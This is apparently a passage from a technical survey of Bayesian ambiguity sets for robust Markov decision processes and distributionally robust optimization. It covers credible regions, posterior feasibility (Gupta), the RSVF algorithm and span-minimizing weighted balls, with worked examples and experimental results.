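The return falls below 0.017 only if p, the true probability of the bad end state, exceeds 0.186. Since p has a Beta(1, 20) posterior, this happens with probability (1 − 0.186)²⁰, or about 0.016. The planner asked for 80% confidence but got 98.4%, and the extra confidence lowers the guaranteed return to about a ninth of the exact floor of 0.153.

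Most of this excess comes from uncertainty that has no effect on the return. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.11 for the probability of each good end state, but only 0.045 for the bad one. The radius therefore mainly reflects uncertainty about how probability divides between the two good end states, which give the same return. A ball has the same radius in every direction, so the opponent can use all of it to raise the probability of the bad end state.

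The published figures for this example are estimates and vary with the draws. Lobo and colleagues report a worst-case return of 0.025 because they round the probability of the bad end state to 0.18. Their radius of 0.277 is also somewhat too small, because the ball holds only about 74% of the posterior, an error that is easy to make with 100 draws. A ball that holds 80% has a radius of about 0.31, and its worst-case return is approximately zero.

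| Method, with δ = 0.2 | Worst probability of the bad end state | Guaranteed return | Posterior probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 0.320 | −0.150 | over 99.9% |
| Credible region, radius from 100 draws | 0.186 | 0.017 | 98.4% |
| Credible region, exact radius | 0.203 | about 0 | 98.9% |
| Exact quantile | 0.077 | 0.153 | 80% |

Other published illustrations need similar care. A conference poster by Petrik and Russell uses the posterior Dirichlet(5, 7, 2) with next-state values of 10, 5 and −1. At 80% confidence, it reports a guarantee of 2.1 for the credible region and a quantile of 5.8. But the poster uses a radius of 0.8, and a ball of that size contains more than 99% of the stated posterior. The correct radius is roughly 0.4, which gives a guarantee of about 3.7. The exact quantile is a little above 5.1. The credible region's guarantee is still too low, but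 by much less than the poster suggests.

The excess confidence also appears in simulations. Petrik and Russell studied a single transition to five states with values from 1 to 5, and generated 200 datasets for each sample size. At 95% confidence, a well-calibrated bound should fail in about 5% of the datasets, but the bounds from the credible region and the Hoeffding sets did not fail in any.

### The cost of covering every state and action

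The three-outcome example has only one uncertain transition vector, so the union bound doesn't enlarge its region. In a larger problem, the bound can be the main reason the regions are large. For example, Lobo and colleagues test an inventory problem with 30 stock levels as states and 30 order sizes as actions. With δ = 0.05, each of the 900 regions may miss its true vector with probability at most 0.05/900, or 1 in 18,000.

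With δ = 0.05, the exact quantile of the three-outcome transition's return is 0.076 when the transition is considered alone. If it is one of 900 such pairs, its share of the failure probability is 0.05/900, or 1 in 18,000. The planner then has to allow for a bad-state probability of 0.387, and the quantile drops to −0.23. This loss is separate from the one caused by the ball's shape, because the calculation doesn't use a ball.

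To estimate a quantile at 1 in 18,000 by sorting, the planner also needs at least 18,000 draws for every pair, or 16 million altogether, to expect even one draw beyond the radius. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 draws per pair in their smaller experiments. With that many, even a radius equal to the largest distance leaves out about 1 in 1,000 of the posterior on average, 18 times the permitted amount. Lobo and colleagues trained on only 80 posterior models at a time in the inventory problem, far too few to estimate a region at this level. The safety theorem assumes an exact radius, so it does not cover a region estimated from so few draws.

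If the 900 posteriors are independent, a sharper inequality than the union bound would barely help. The probability that all the regions hold is then the product of the individual probabilities, so each region can fail with probability 1 − 0.95^(1/900), or about 1 in 17,500. The union bound allows 1 in 18,000, so nearly all of the added conservatism comes from requiring 900 regions to hold at the same time. The union bound can be much looser when the posteriors are strongly correlated, as they may be in a hierarchical model.

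## Why containing the true model asks for too much

In the three-outcome example, a planner who asked for 80% confidence got 98.9% from an exactly sized credible region. Part of the excess came from the shape of the ball, but with many unknowns the problem would persist even with a better shape. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gupta 2015; journal version 2019) calculates how much of the excess remains even with the best shape. The paper concerns distributionally robust optimization, in which a planner looks for the decision that does best against the worst probability distribution in an ambiguity set. A planner with a posterior can use a set that probably does not contain the true model and still promise a result with the required confidence.

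### One bound for all policies, or one for each

Let L(π) be the worst return of a policy π over the ambiguity set. If the set is a credible region, then

Pr( L(π) ≤ ρ(π, P) for every π | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a joint guarantee, since it gives the probability that none of the bounds fails. A planner who will carry out only one policy can manage with a separate guarantee for each:

for every π, Pr( L(π) ≤ ρ(π, P) | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

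The only change is that "for every π" is now outside the probability. Under the joint guarantee, the models on which any bound fails have a total posterior probability of at most δ. The separate guarantee allows each policy's bound to fail on its own set of models with posterior probability up to δ, and these sets need not overlap.

Suppose we add a second action to the three-outcome example. The original action returns 0.25 − 1.25p, where p is the probability of the bad end state and has a Beta(1, 20) posterior. The new action returns p, so its return rises as the original action's falls. With δ = 0.2, we use the interval from 0.011 to 0.077, the 20% and 80% quantiles of p, as the ambiguity set. The original action's worst return over this interval is 0.153, and its true return is lower only if p is above 0.077. The new action's worst return is 0.011, and its true return is lower only if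 p is below 0.011. Each bound therefore holds with 80% confidence, although the interval contains the true p with only 60% probability.

The separate guarantee is enough for a Bayesian planner. It covers every fixed policy, and the policy the planner computes from the data is fixed because the data are fixed. The planner can therefore search millions of policies for the one with the highest bound without weakening the guarantee, provided the search uses no information about the model that the posterior leaves out.

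A frequentist planner can't reason this way, because the data are random and the chosen policy varies with them. Suppose there are 100 policies, each with a true return of zero, and the planner has an independent estimate of each return with a standard error of 1. Subtracting 1.645 from an estimate gives a valid 95% lower bound for that policy. But the planner will choose the policy with the highest bound, which favors policies whose estimates are too high. The highest of the 100 bounds is above zero with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

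A Bayesian planner avoids this error only if the prior is reasonable. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 2.5, which gives a frequentist lower bound of about 0.86. If the prior for returns has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the posterior mean for that policy is only 0.5, and its 95% lower bound is −0.24. With a nearly flat prior, however, the Bayesian lower bound is also about 0.86, and the planner's 95% belief in it is sound only if returns vary as widely as the prior implies.

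Lam (2016) studied the same gap from the frequentist side in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In one experiment, a retailer ordered a fixed 30 units and estimated the expected loss from 30 observations of demand. Intervals from the usual 95% confidence region contained the true expected loss in 99.6% of 1,000 trials when demand could take five values, and in every trial when it could take ten or more. Lam then shrank the region to the size appropriate for a single unknown number, and coverage for five values fell to 94.1%, close to the intended 95%. When demand is continuous, the smaller region can't contain the true distribution, because its distributions give weight only to values in the data. Its intervals still contained the true expected loss in 94.5% of trials with 50 observations.

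That result holds for an order size fixed in advance. If the retailer chooses the order after seeing the data, Lam's guarantee requires a larger radius that covers all order sizes at once. The increase depends on how strongly the estimation errors for different order sizes are correlated.

Another frequentist remedy is to split the data. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, use one part to find a candidate decision and the other to bound its expected cost. The ambiguity set consists of every distribution under which the candidate's expected cost is no more than the bound. One version of the bound uses Hoeffding's inequality for a single average, so it has no term that grows with the number of outcomes. The original three-outcome example has only one action, so no split is needed, and the 18 observations give a lower bound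 on the return of −0.014, compared with −0.150 from the full Hoeffding set.

The set that Schuurmans and Patrinos build does contain the true distribution with the stated confidence. This is easy to achieve because the set restricts distributions in only one direction. It becomes difficult when one set has to be narrow in every direction at once.

### Posterior feasibility

Gupta considers a planner who wants a decision x to meet the condition g(θ, x) ≤ 0, where θ is the vector of unknown quantities. To promise a return of at least y, for instance, the planner sets g equal to y minus the return. An ambiguity set C satisfies posterior feasibility if every decision that meets the condition for all θ in C also meets it with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. This is the separate guarantee stated for general decisions.

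Every credible region satisfies posterior feasibility, but the converse is false, as the 60% interval shows. Credible regions are still used, for example in *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025), which notes that any such region also meets a Bayesian feasibility guarantee.

To find smaller sets, Gupta assumes that g is concave in θ, which includes the case where it is linear. The problem then reduces to a condition on the support function of the set,

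h(v) = max over θ in C of v · θ,

which measures how far C extends in the direction v. A closed convex set satisfies posterior feasibility for all concave constraints exactly when

Pr( v · θ ≤ h(v) | data ) ≥ 1 − δ for every direction v.

Geometrically, every half-space that contains C must have posterior probability at least 1 − δ, although C itself may have much less. For a return of the form w · θ, setting v = −w turns the condition into the requirement that the worst return over C not exceed the VaR.

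The proof relies on g being concave. Suppose a decision meets the condition everywhere in C, and let t be a small positive number. Because g is concave, the values of θ for which g is at least t form a convex set, and this set does not overlap C. A flat boundary can therefore separate the two, so all the values where the decision fails by t or more lie in a half-space beyond C, which has posterior probability at most δ. Letting t shrink to zero shows that the decision fails with posterior probability at most δ.

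The ideal set would extend in each direction v exactly as far as the (1 − δ)-quantile of v · θ. With two possible outcomes, this set always exists. It is the interval between the δ-quantile and the (1 − δ)-quantile of one of the probabilities, such as the interval from 0.011 to 0.077.

With three outcomes, there may be no smallest set that reaches the quantile in every direction. Suppose the posterior is uniform over all vectors of three probabilities and δ = 0.2. The quantile is 0.889 in the directions (8/9, 10/9, 0) and (10/9, 8/9, 0). A set that extends exactly this far in both directions can't extend farther than 0.889 in their average direction, (1, 1, 0), where the quantile is 0.894, so the set is slightly too small. The planner has to enlarge it, and different enlargements give different sets, none of which lies inside all the others.

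Gupta avoids this difficulty by looking at large datasets. Under mild conditions, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the posterior approaches a Gaussian distribution as data accumulate, for any prior that doesn't exclude the neighbourhood of the truth. For a Gaussian posterior, the ideal set exists and is an ellipsoid. Gupta proves that, with enough data, enlarging this ellipsoid by any small percentage makes it satisfy posterior feasibility, and shrinking it by any small percentage makes it fit inside every convex set that satisfies posterior feasibility. In this sense, the ellipsoid is asymptotically the smallest such set.

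### The Gaussian case

Let θ have a Gaussian posterior in r dimensions, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. With Σ factored as LLᵀ, we can write θ = μ + Lu, where u is a vector of r independent standard normal variables. An ellipsoid around μ that follows the shape of the posterior becomes the ball |u| ≤ k in the coordinates u.

For a return w · θ,

w · θ = w · μ + (Lᵀw) · u.

The worst point of the ball lies directly opposite Lᵀw, at distance k from the centre. The worst return is therefore

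w · μ − k √(wᵀΣw),

which is k standard deviations below the mean return.

To be a credible region, the ellipsoid must contain 1 − δ of the posterior probability. The squared length |u|² is the sum of r squared standard normal variables, so it follows a χ² distribution with r degrees of freedom, and k must be the square root of that distribution's (1 − δ)-quantile. But the return is a single Gaussian variable, so the guarantee requires only the normal quantile z from the cone program described earlier. At δ = 0.05, z is 1.645 for any number of dimensions.

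The table compares the two radii at δ = 0.05. A probability vector over d next states has d − 1 dimensions because its entries sum to one, so the rows correspond to 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100 next states.

| Dimensions | Worst return over the credible region, in standard deviations below the mean | Ratio to the 1.645 needed | Confidence actually obtained | Probability that the smallest set contains the true model |
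|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.2 | 97.5% | 90% |
| 4 | 3.08 | 1.9 | 99.9% | 39% |
| 9 | 4.11 | 2.5 | 99.998% | 2.5% |
| 49 | 8.14 | 5.0 | all but 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | under 10⁻²¹ |
| 99 | 11.10 | 6.7 | all but 6 × 10⁻²⁹ | under 10⁻⁵⁷ |

No real posterior is Gaussian so far into its tails, so the smallest probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. The ratios are more reliable. With 100 possible next states, the credible region subtracts nearly seven times as much from the mean return as the guarantee requires.

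The ratio grows because a typical draw from a Gaussian in r dimensions lies about √r standard deviations from the centre, and a credible region has to extend far enough to include such draws. For any particular return, though, most of that distance is in directions that don't affect it.

Choosing a different shape can't avoid this growth. If a region fits inside the smallest ellipsoid enlarged by a factor α, it contains no more posterior probability than the enlarged ellipsoid, which contains less than 1 − δ whenever α is below the ratio in the table. In some direction, every credible region must therefore extend at least that ratio times as far as the smallest ellipsoid. The χ² quantile is roughly proportional to r for large r, so the ratio grows like √r, or like √d for probability vectors.

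Gupta proves a stronger result for φ-divergence sets, a popular family that includes the Kullback–Leibler sets. At their usual radius, these sets are too large by this ratio in every direction, so the planner faces the full excess whichever decision turns out to be best.

### Near-optimal sets

The smallest ellipsoid is a benchmark for large datasets and may not provide the intended confidence when data are limited. Gupta therefore constructs sets that satisfy posterior feasibility for any amount of data. He calls them near-optimal if, as data accumulate, they are larger than the smallest set by at most a constant factor that does not depend on the dimension.

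The most general construction uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which needs only the posterior mean and covariance:

(θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ) ≤ (1 − δ)/δ.

For a Dirichlet posterior whose parameters sum to τ₀, this becomes

Σ (θᵢ − μᵢ)² / μᵢ ≤ (1 − δ) / ( δ(τ₀ + 1) ).

This set has the same form as an established χ² set, but the right-hand side of the established set is usually the (1 − δ)-quantile of the χ² distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by the number of observations N. That quantile grows with d, while (1 − δ)/δ does not.

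A second construction applies only to Dirichlet posteriors and is usually tighter:

Σ μᵢ ln( μᵢ/θᵢ ) ≤ ln(1/δ) / τ₀.

This is a Kullback–Leibler set with the estimate and the candidate in the opposite order from the one Nilim and El Ghaoui used. Its proof relies on the fact that a Dirichlet vector has the same distribution as a list of independent gamma variables Yᵢ divided by their total. The event v · θ ≥ t is therefore the same as

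Σ (vᵢ − t) Yᵢ ≥ 0.

The terms of this sum are independent, so applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the sum bounds the probability of the event by a product. Requiring the product to be at most δ gives an upper bound on the quantile of v · θ, and that bound is the support function of the set.

At δ = 0.05, the Chebyshev set is 2.65 times as large as the smallest set, and the Kullback–Leibler set is 1.49 times as large. As δ falls to 0.01, the Chebyshev factor rises to 4.28 and the Kullback–Leibler factor drops to 1.30. Gupta therefore advises against the Chebyshev set when δ is small.

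The factors also show that the new sets are most useful when there are many possible outcomes. For large datasets, the Kullback–Leibler set is the same size as a well-shaped credible region when there are three outcomes (two dimensions), because the χ² quantile with two degrees of freedom equals 2 ln(1/δ). With 100 outcomes, it is about 4.5 times smaller. At δ = 0.05, the Chebyshev set is smaller than a credible ellipsoid only in 11 or more dimensions.

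In the three-outcome example with δ = 0.2, the Chebyshev set guarantees a return of 0.077 and the Kullback–Leibler set guarantees 0.029. The credible ball guarantees about zero, and the exact floor is 0.153. In such a small problem, the improvement over the ball comes mainly from shape, since both sets are narrow where the posterior is narrow. Both are still more cautious than the planner asked for, because the posterior probability of reaching the guaranteed return is 94.9% for the Chebyshev set and 98.0% for the Kullback–Leibler set, above the requested 80%.

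The large-sample factors would also have predicted the wrong winner, since at δ = 0.2 they favour the Kullback–Leibler set by 2.13 to 2.38. Gupta's simulations showed that the order of the sets can change when data are scarce. For planners who can accept an approximate guarantee, the paper suggests tuning the radius by cross-validation, because a good radius should shrink like 1/√N and not depend on the dimension.

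### The portfolio experiments

Gupta tested the sets on an investment problem with twelve funds, each representing an industry. The investor maximizes the worst-case expected return subject to a limit on the average loss in the worst tenth of months. This average is a CVaR, taken over chance within one model rather than uncertainty about the model. It is concave in the probabilities of the market outcomes, so the theory applies.

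In the simulations, the true distribution gave equal probability to each of 72 monthly returns from December 2008 to December 2014, and the risk limit was 3%. Gupta repeatedly drew datasets from this distribution, built portfolios with δ = 0.1 and checked them against the true distribution. He compared each near-optimal set with one of the same form that had the usual confidence-region radius, so any differences came from size alone. With 72 outcomes, the theory predicts that a confidence region will be about seven times larger than necessary.

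With 200 observations, the investor using the χ² confidence region invested in no fund in 91% of the 1,000 runs, because no investment was safe against every distribution in the set. With the Kullback–Leibler confidence region, this happened in 99% of runs. With 300 observations, the rates were still 51% and 81%. The near-optimal sets always led to some investment and kept the true risk below 3% in at least 90% of runs. An investor who used the observed frequencies without an ambiguity set exceeded the 3% limit about half the time, even with a lot of data.

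This test is frequentist because the true distribution stayed fixed while the data varied, so the Bayesian guarantee did not ensure success. Gupta also tested a bad prior by adding weight to a single market outcome. With 300 real observations, the Kullback–Leibler portfolio stayed within the risk limit in 90% of runs until the false prior weighed as much as about 174 additional observations. The portfolios therefore tolerate a bad prior fairly well in this problem, though that much false confidence could occur in practice.

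A second test used real returns from March 1998 to December 2014. Each month, the investor assumed the next return would resemble one of the previous 36. The risk limit was 6%.

| Method | Average monthly return | Average loss in the worst tenth of months |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev set (χ² form), near-optimal radius | 0.40% | 4.93% |
| Kullback–Leibler set, near-optimal radius | 0.41% | 5.95% |
| χ² set, confidence-region radius | −0.02% | 0.09% |
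| Kullback–Leibler set, confidence-region radius | −0.04% | 0.05% |
| Observed frequencies, no ambiguity set | 0.52% | 8.72% |

The confidence regions again kept the investor out of the market most of the time. With the smaller sets, the investor earned about four-fifths of the return available without an ambiguity set and stayed within the limit, though only narrowly with the Kullback–Leibler set. Monthly returns are neither independent nor confined to the previous 36 values, so the result does not depend on the model being exactly right, but it comes from only one history of one market.

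### Where the saving disappears

The smaller sets work because a hyperplane can separate the set from the values where a decision fails. If the constraint is not concave, those values may surround the set, and no single half-space will contain them all.

Suppose the planner wants to promise that the unknown vector θ lies within a distance x of the posterior mean, measured in posterior standard deviations. The constraint is |u|² − x² ≤ 0, a convex quadratic in θ. In nine dimensions at δ = 0.05, the smallest ellipsoid has radius 1.645, so a planner using it would promise a distance of at most 1.645. The table shows that this promise would hold with a probability of only 2.5%. For the planner's promise to hold with 95% probability, the ellipsoid needs a radius of 4.11, which makes it a credible region. Gupta proves more generally, using a quadratic centred on the true parameter, that any set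 satisfying posterior feasibility for this one constraint has to be about as large as a credible region when there is enough data.

The constraint for a promise that the return will be at least y is concave when the return is convex in the unknown quantities. This holds for a linear return and for the return from running the machine in the earlier replacement example, 1/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is convex in the breakdown probability p.

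When the planner knows the transition probabilities, the return is linear in the rewards, so Gupta's argument applies to the whole problem. In the earlier example with two uncertain rewards, tossing a fair coin between the actions gave a 95% floor of 4.18, but its worst case over an ellipsoidal 95% credible region would be only 1.35. With 900 uncertain rewards, one for each of 30 actions in 30 states, using the credible region would subtract about 19 times as many standard deviations as necessary.

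Returns are also linear in the transition probabilities of a single step if the values of the next states are fixed, but not in the whole transition model, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. Suppose the system earns a reward of 1 only if two successive transitions succeed, with unknown probabilities p and q. Ignoring discounting, the return is pq, which is neither convex nor concave. Let the planner have independent uniform distributions over p and q, and set δ = 0.2.

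For a linear return ap + bq with positive a and b of similar size, the 20% quantile is √(0.4ab). This is also the smallest value of ap + bq along the curve pq = 0.1. The smallest set that protects all linear returns therefore touches this curve without crossing it, and the worst value of pq over the set is 0.1. But the probability that pq is below 0.1 is 0.1 × (1 + ln 10), or 33%, so a guarantee of 0.1 would fail more often than the intended 20%. The lower bound that holds with 80% confidence is 0.05.

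Petrik and Russell note that Gupta's setting and aims differ from their own and do not carry over easily to robust MDPs. Their alternative is to apply the quantifier argument to one step at a time, which Lobo and colleagues later developed into a method based on quantiles. The safety proof for credible regions needs only one inequality at each state and action: the worst value of p · V̂ over the ambiguity set must not exceed its value under the true transition vector. Here V̂ is the robust value function. A credible region provides this inequality for every possible value function at once:

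Pr( min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of p · v ≤ p\* · v for every v | data ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where p\* is the true transition vector for that state and action. But the planner computes V̂ from the data, so it is fixed under the posterior, just as the chosen policy is. It is therefore enough for the inequality to hold with probability 1 − δ for each v separately. Petrik and Russell then weaken the requirement further, because the inequality has to hold only for the V̂ of the policy that the planner finally adopts. The planner must still divide δ among the states and actions, as with credible regions, but each set now has to be safe in only one direction. That direction depends on V̂, which in turn depends on the sets, so the planner can't simply build the sets first and solve the robust MDP afterwards.

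## Fitting the set to the value function, 2018 to 2021

In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) dealt with this circular dependence between the sets and the value function using an algorithm called RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions). RSVF builds sets that are safe for a guessed value function, solves the robust MDP, and then checks whether the sets are also safe for the resulting value function. A second method, developed between 2019 and 2021, keeps the credible region but reshapes it to be narrow in the direction that affects the return.

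### Safety at a single value function

For a fixed policy, let T̂ be the one-step update that uses the worst transition vector in each ambiguity set, and let T be the same update with the true vectors. The robust value function satisfies V̂ = T̂V̂, and the true value function satisfies V = TV. RSVF relies on a lemma that Petrik and Russell prove:

if T̂V̂ ≤ TV̂ in every state, then V̂ ≤ V in every state.

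The contraction argument that showed that credible regions are safe also proves this lemma, because it used the true vectors' presence in those regions only to establish T̂V̂ ≤ TV̂.

The condition compares the two updates only at V̂, so V̂ is still a valid lower bound even if the sets produce updates that are much too optimistic at every other value function, and even if they exclude the true transition vectors.

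### Touching a half-space

Take one state and action, with true transition vector p\*, and suppose for now that the planner knows the value function v. Let g(v) be the highest floor that p\* · v reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − δ/(SA). To estimate it, the planner draws transition vectors from the posterior, multiplies each by v and sorts the results. The vectors that are bad enough to be safe form a half-space, restricted to valid probability vectors:

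K(v) = { p : p · v ≤ g(v) }.

An ambiguity set gives a valid bound for v, with the required probability, if and only if it shares at least one point with the half-space K(v). If it does, its worst value is at most g(v), and therefore at most p\* · v with the required probability. Otherwise its worst value is above g(v), which is the highest lower bound the posterior allows, so the bound fails too often.

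When v is known, the size of the set hardly matters. The published version of Petrik and Russell's paper gives the largest set that yields the exact floor, the half-space of all vectors with p · v ≥ g(v). A single vector with p · v = g(v) yields the same floor. In the three-outcome example, the half-space contains all models in which the bad end state has a probability of at least 0.077. A set containing only one model, with a bad-state probability of exactly 0.077, guarantees a return of 0.153, the exact VaR.

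The planner needs a larger set only because the value function is unknown. Given a list of candidate value functions, RSVF looks for the smallest L1 ball that touches the half-space of every candidate. It chooses the centre p to minimize

the maximum over candidates v of the minimum over q in K(v) of ‖q − p‖₁,

and this minimum is the radius. The planner can find both by solving a linear program.

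The 2018 paper's definition of the ball requires each q to lie on the boundary of its half-space, where q · v = g(v), while the 2019 paper's definition allows any q in the half-space. With a single candidate, the 2019 definition therefore permits a ball of radius zero deep inside the half-space, which the boundary condition rules out. In the three-outcome example, the 2019 definition would allow a ball containing only the model that always leads to the bad end state, for a guaranteed return of −1.

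### The loop

In the 2018 version, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the MDP for the posterior mean model, and put its value function on the list of candidates.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest ball that touches the half-space of every candidate.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls to get a new policy and a new value function.
4. Test whether every ball touches the half-space of the new value function. If so, return the policy and its robust return.
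5. Otherwise, add the new value function to the list and go back to step 2.

An example with one uncertain transition shows how much the ball can change between rounds. Petrik and Russell use the Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior from earlier, with δ = 0.1 and the two candidate value functions (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three next states, the first half-space requires p₃ ≤ 0.288 and the second requires 2p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.550. No model meets both conditions, because p₃ ≤ 0.288 makes p₁ + p₂, and therefore 2p₁ + p₂, at least 0.712. The smallest ball that touches both half-spaces has a radius of 0.16.

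That ball is far from the posterior mean of (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). In every model it contains, the probability of the second state, p₂, is at least 0.47, and the posterior probability that p₂ is that high is only about 3%. The ball therefore almost certainly excludes the true model, but its worst values for the two candidates are exactly the lower bounds that hold with 90% probability.

Suppose that solving the robust MDP now produces the value function (0, 1, 0). The ball's worst value for it is at least 0.47, but the 90% floor is 0.096, so the test fails. Without the test, the planner would give a guarantee that is wrong with probability about 97%. After RSVF adds the third candidate, the smallest ball is nearly twice as wide, and its center moves close to the posterior mean.

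| Set | Radius | Centre | Posterior probability of containing the true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSVF, one candidate | 0 | any model with p₃ = 0.288 | 0 |
| RSVF, two candidates | 0.16 | (0.04, 0.59, 0.37), for example | at most 3% |
| RSVF, three candidates | 0.31 | (0.31, 0.25, 0.44) | roughly 60% |
| 90% credible region | 0.50 | (0.31, 0.23, 0.46) | 90% |

The three-candidate ball gives the exact floor for all three value functions. The credible region guarantees only 0.21 for the first, where the exact floor is 0.29, and 0.34 for the second, where it is 0.55. The RSVF ball would keep growing with more candidates, so the advantage depends on the algorithm stopping early.

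### What the theorem guarantees

The safety theorem applies if RSVF stops. Let π̂ be the policy it returns and ρ̂ the robust return it reports. Then

Pr( ρ̂ ≤ ρ(π̂, P) | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Because every ball passed the final test, the one-step comparison holds for each state-action pair with probability at least 1 − δ/(SA). By the union bound, it holds for all pairs simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and the lemma then applies.

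This proof requires slightly more than the lemma does. The lemma uses only the actions the final policy takes, and a deterministic policy takes one in each state. Since the data determine that policy, the planner could divide δ among the S states alone. In the inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, each comparison could then fail with probability 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 18,000.

The theorem also doesn't show that the reported return is close to the best possible lower bound. Petrik and Russell acknowledge this and leave tightness to experiments. They add that RSVF doesn't work for frequentist guarantees because, as noted earlier, the value function would then vary with the random data.

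RSVF may never stop. Russel and Petrik state that the value functions can't increase from one round to the next, although the example shows that the balls are not nested. Even if the value functions only decrease, they could approach a limit without passing the stopping test. The 2018 paper suggests stopping once the value function falls below the one from credible regions, since RSVF then has no advantage. The published 2019 paper's implementation switches to credible regions after 100 rounds.

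The preprint of that paper suggests a less drastic fallback, using credible regions only for the states and actions that fail the test. Replacing some of the balls changes the value function, so the planner would have to re-solve the robust MDP and retest the remaining balls. This ends after at most SA further rounds if the planner leaves the other balls unchanged, because a credible region passes the test for every value function.

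### Experiments with RSVF

In the one-step problem described earlier, the bounds from credible regions and Hoeffding sets never failed. Petrik and Russell found that RSVF's bound failed in about 5% of the 200 datasets of each size, as a 95% guarantee allows. RSVF's guaranteed returns were also higher than those of the other two methods, with both a uniform prior and an informative prior over demand.

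Because the value function was fixed in advance, RSVF needed only one round, and its bound was the 5% quantile of the posterior. The experiment confirms that this quantile is well calibrated when the true model comes from the assumed prior, but it does not test RSVF's iterative loop.

Petrik and Russell also tested RSVF on two complete MDPs. On one of them, RiverSwim, they ran 100 repetitions with the same number of observations for each state, and RSVF came much closer to the true optimal return than credible regions did.

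The other problem concerns an invasive species whose population grows by a random factor each year, up to the carrying capacity of the land. A manager observes a noisy population count and decides whether to pay for a treatment that slows the growth. The MDP has 20 population levels and two actions, and the prior incorporates the growth equation. In the 2018 version of this experiment, Russel and Petrik found that RSVF's bounds were almost twice as tight as those from credible regions.

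In both MDPs, however, the guarantees from all the robust methods, including RSVF, held every time. If RSVF's true failure rate on RiverSwim had been 5%, the probability of no failures in 100 datasets would have been about 0.6%, so RSVF was still more cautious than the planner asked for.

Russel and Petrik give three reasons for this. The union bound divides the failure probability among all states and actions, so with RiverSwim's six states and two actions, each comparison may fail with probability at most 1/240. The balls are also an approximation, because they must touch the half-spaces of every value function on the list, including those the algorithm has since abandoned. Finally, rectangularity lets the opponent choose the worst transition for every state and action at once.

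The small number of posterior draws makes these results less certain. In the population model, each comparison may fail once in 800 times, so with 1,000 draws the estimated floor is nearly the lowest value drawn and varies a lot from one set of draws to another.

The conference reviewers of the Petrik and Russell paper found the experiments small and noted that the paper did not analyze tightness or how much computation the method needs. One reviewer also asked what robustness adds for a planner with an accurate prior, who could maximize the expected return over the posterior. One answer comes from the machine replacement example, where one policy had the better average return and the other had the better 95% floor under the same prior, so the owner still had to decide which mattered more. The reviewer's other concern, that a wrong prior invalidates the guarantee, applies to every Bayesian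 method discussed here.

### The span of a set

Unlike RSVF sets, credible regions are safe for every value function, so a planner who shapes them around a poor guess gets a lower return but keeps the guarantee. Behzadian, Russel, Petrik and Ho use this property in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (final version 2021). They still require the set to contain the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, but look for a better shape.

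Their measure of shape is the span. For one state and action, let z be the vector with entries z(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV̂(s′), the reward plus the discounted robust value of each next state. The span of the set along z is

β = max over p, q in 𝒫(s, a) of (p − q) · z.

The span of an ambiguity set measures how much the choice of model within the set can change the value of one step. A large set can still have a small span if it extends mainly in directions that leave this value unchanged.

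The main theorem bounds the return lost by using the robust MDP. Let y\* be the best floor that any policy can achieve under the percentile criterion, and let ρ̂ be the optimal robust return. For δ below one half,

0 ≤ y\* − ρ̂ ≤ β_max / (1 − γ),

where β_max is the largest span over all states and actions. To see why, suppose that the set contains the true model. Replacing the worst transition vector with the true one then raises the value of any single step by at most β_max. Over the whole run, these differences add up to at most β_max(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is β_max/(1 − γ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy has a true return above ρ̂ + β_max/(1 − γ). The policy that achieves y\* has a return of at least y\*, also with probability at least 1 − δ. Since both probabilities exceed one half, the two events must overlap, which is possible only if y\* is no higher than the bound.

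The bound can be very loose. In the three-outcome example, the exact credible ball has a span of about 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the theorem limits the loss to 2.5, but the highest and lowest possible returns differ by only 1.25, and the actual loss is about 0.15. The theorem is more useful as a guide to which sets will work well, and it explains why simply minimizing the volume of a credible region may give disappointing results.

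### Weighted balls

To reduce the span, Behzadian and colleagues give each next state its own weight. The weighted L1 ball is

𝒫(s, a) = { p : Σ wᵢ |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ ψ },

where p̄ is the posterior mean. They also consider a weighted L∞ ball, which limits the largest of the terms wᵢ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| instead of their sum. In both cases, a high weight makes it expensive for the opponent to change the probability of that state. If the prior rules a transition out, the planner can give it an infinite weight and keep its probability at zero.

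Minimizing the span exactly is difficult, so they minimize an upper bound. Because probabilities sum to one, subtracting a constant λ from every entry of z has no effect on the span. For the L1 ball, this leads to

β ≤ 2ψ · max over i of |zᵢ − λ| / wᵢ,

and for the L∞ ball the maximum becomes a sum. The planner fixes the overall scale by requiring the squared weights to sum to one. For a given λ, the best weights then have a simple form:

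- for the L1 ball, wᵢ is proportional to |zᵢ − λ|;
- for the L∞ ball, wᵢ is proportional to the cube root of |zᵢ − λ|.

The weights are therefore highest for next states with extreme values, where a shift in probability changes the return most. Russel and colleagues, who derived the same formulas in 2019, recommend setting λ halfway between the highest and lowest entries of z for the L1 ball, and at the median for the L∞ ball. The algorithm in the 2021 paper lists the two formulas under the opposite norms, but the paper's proofs agree with the assignment given here.

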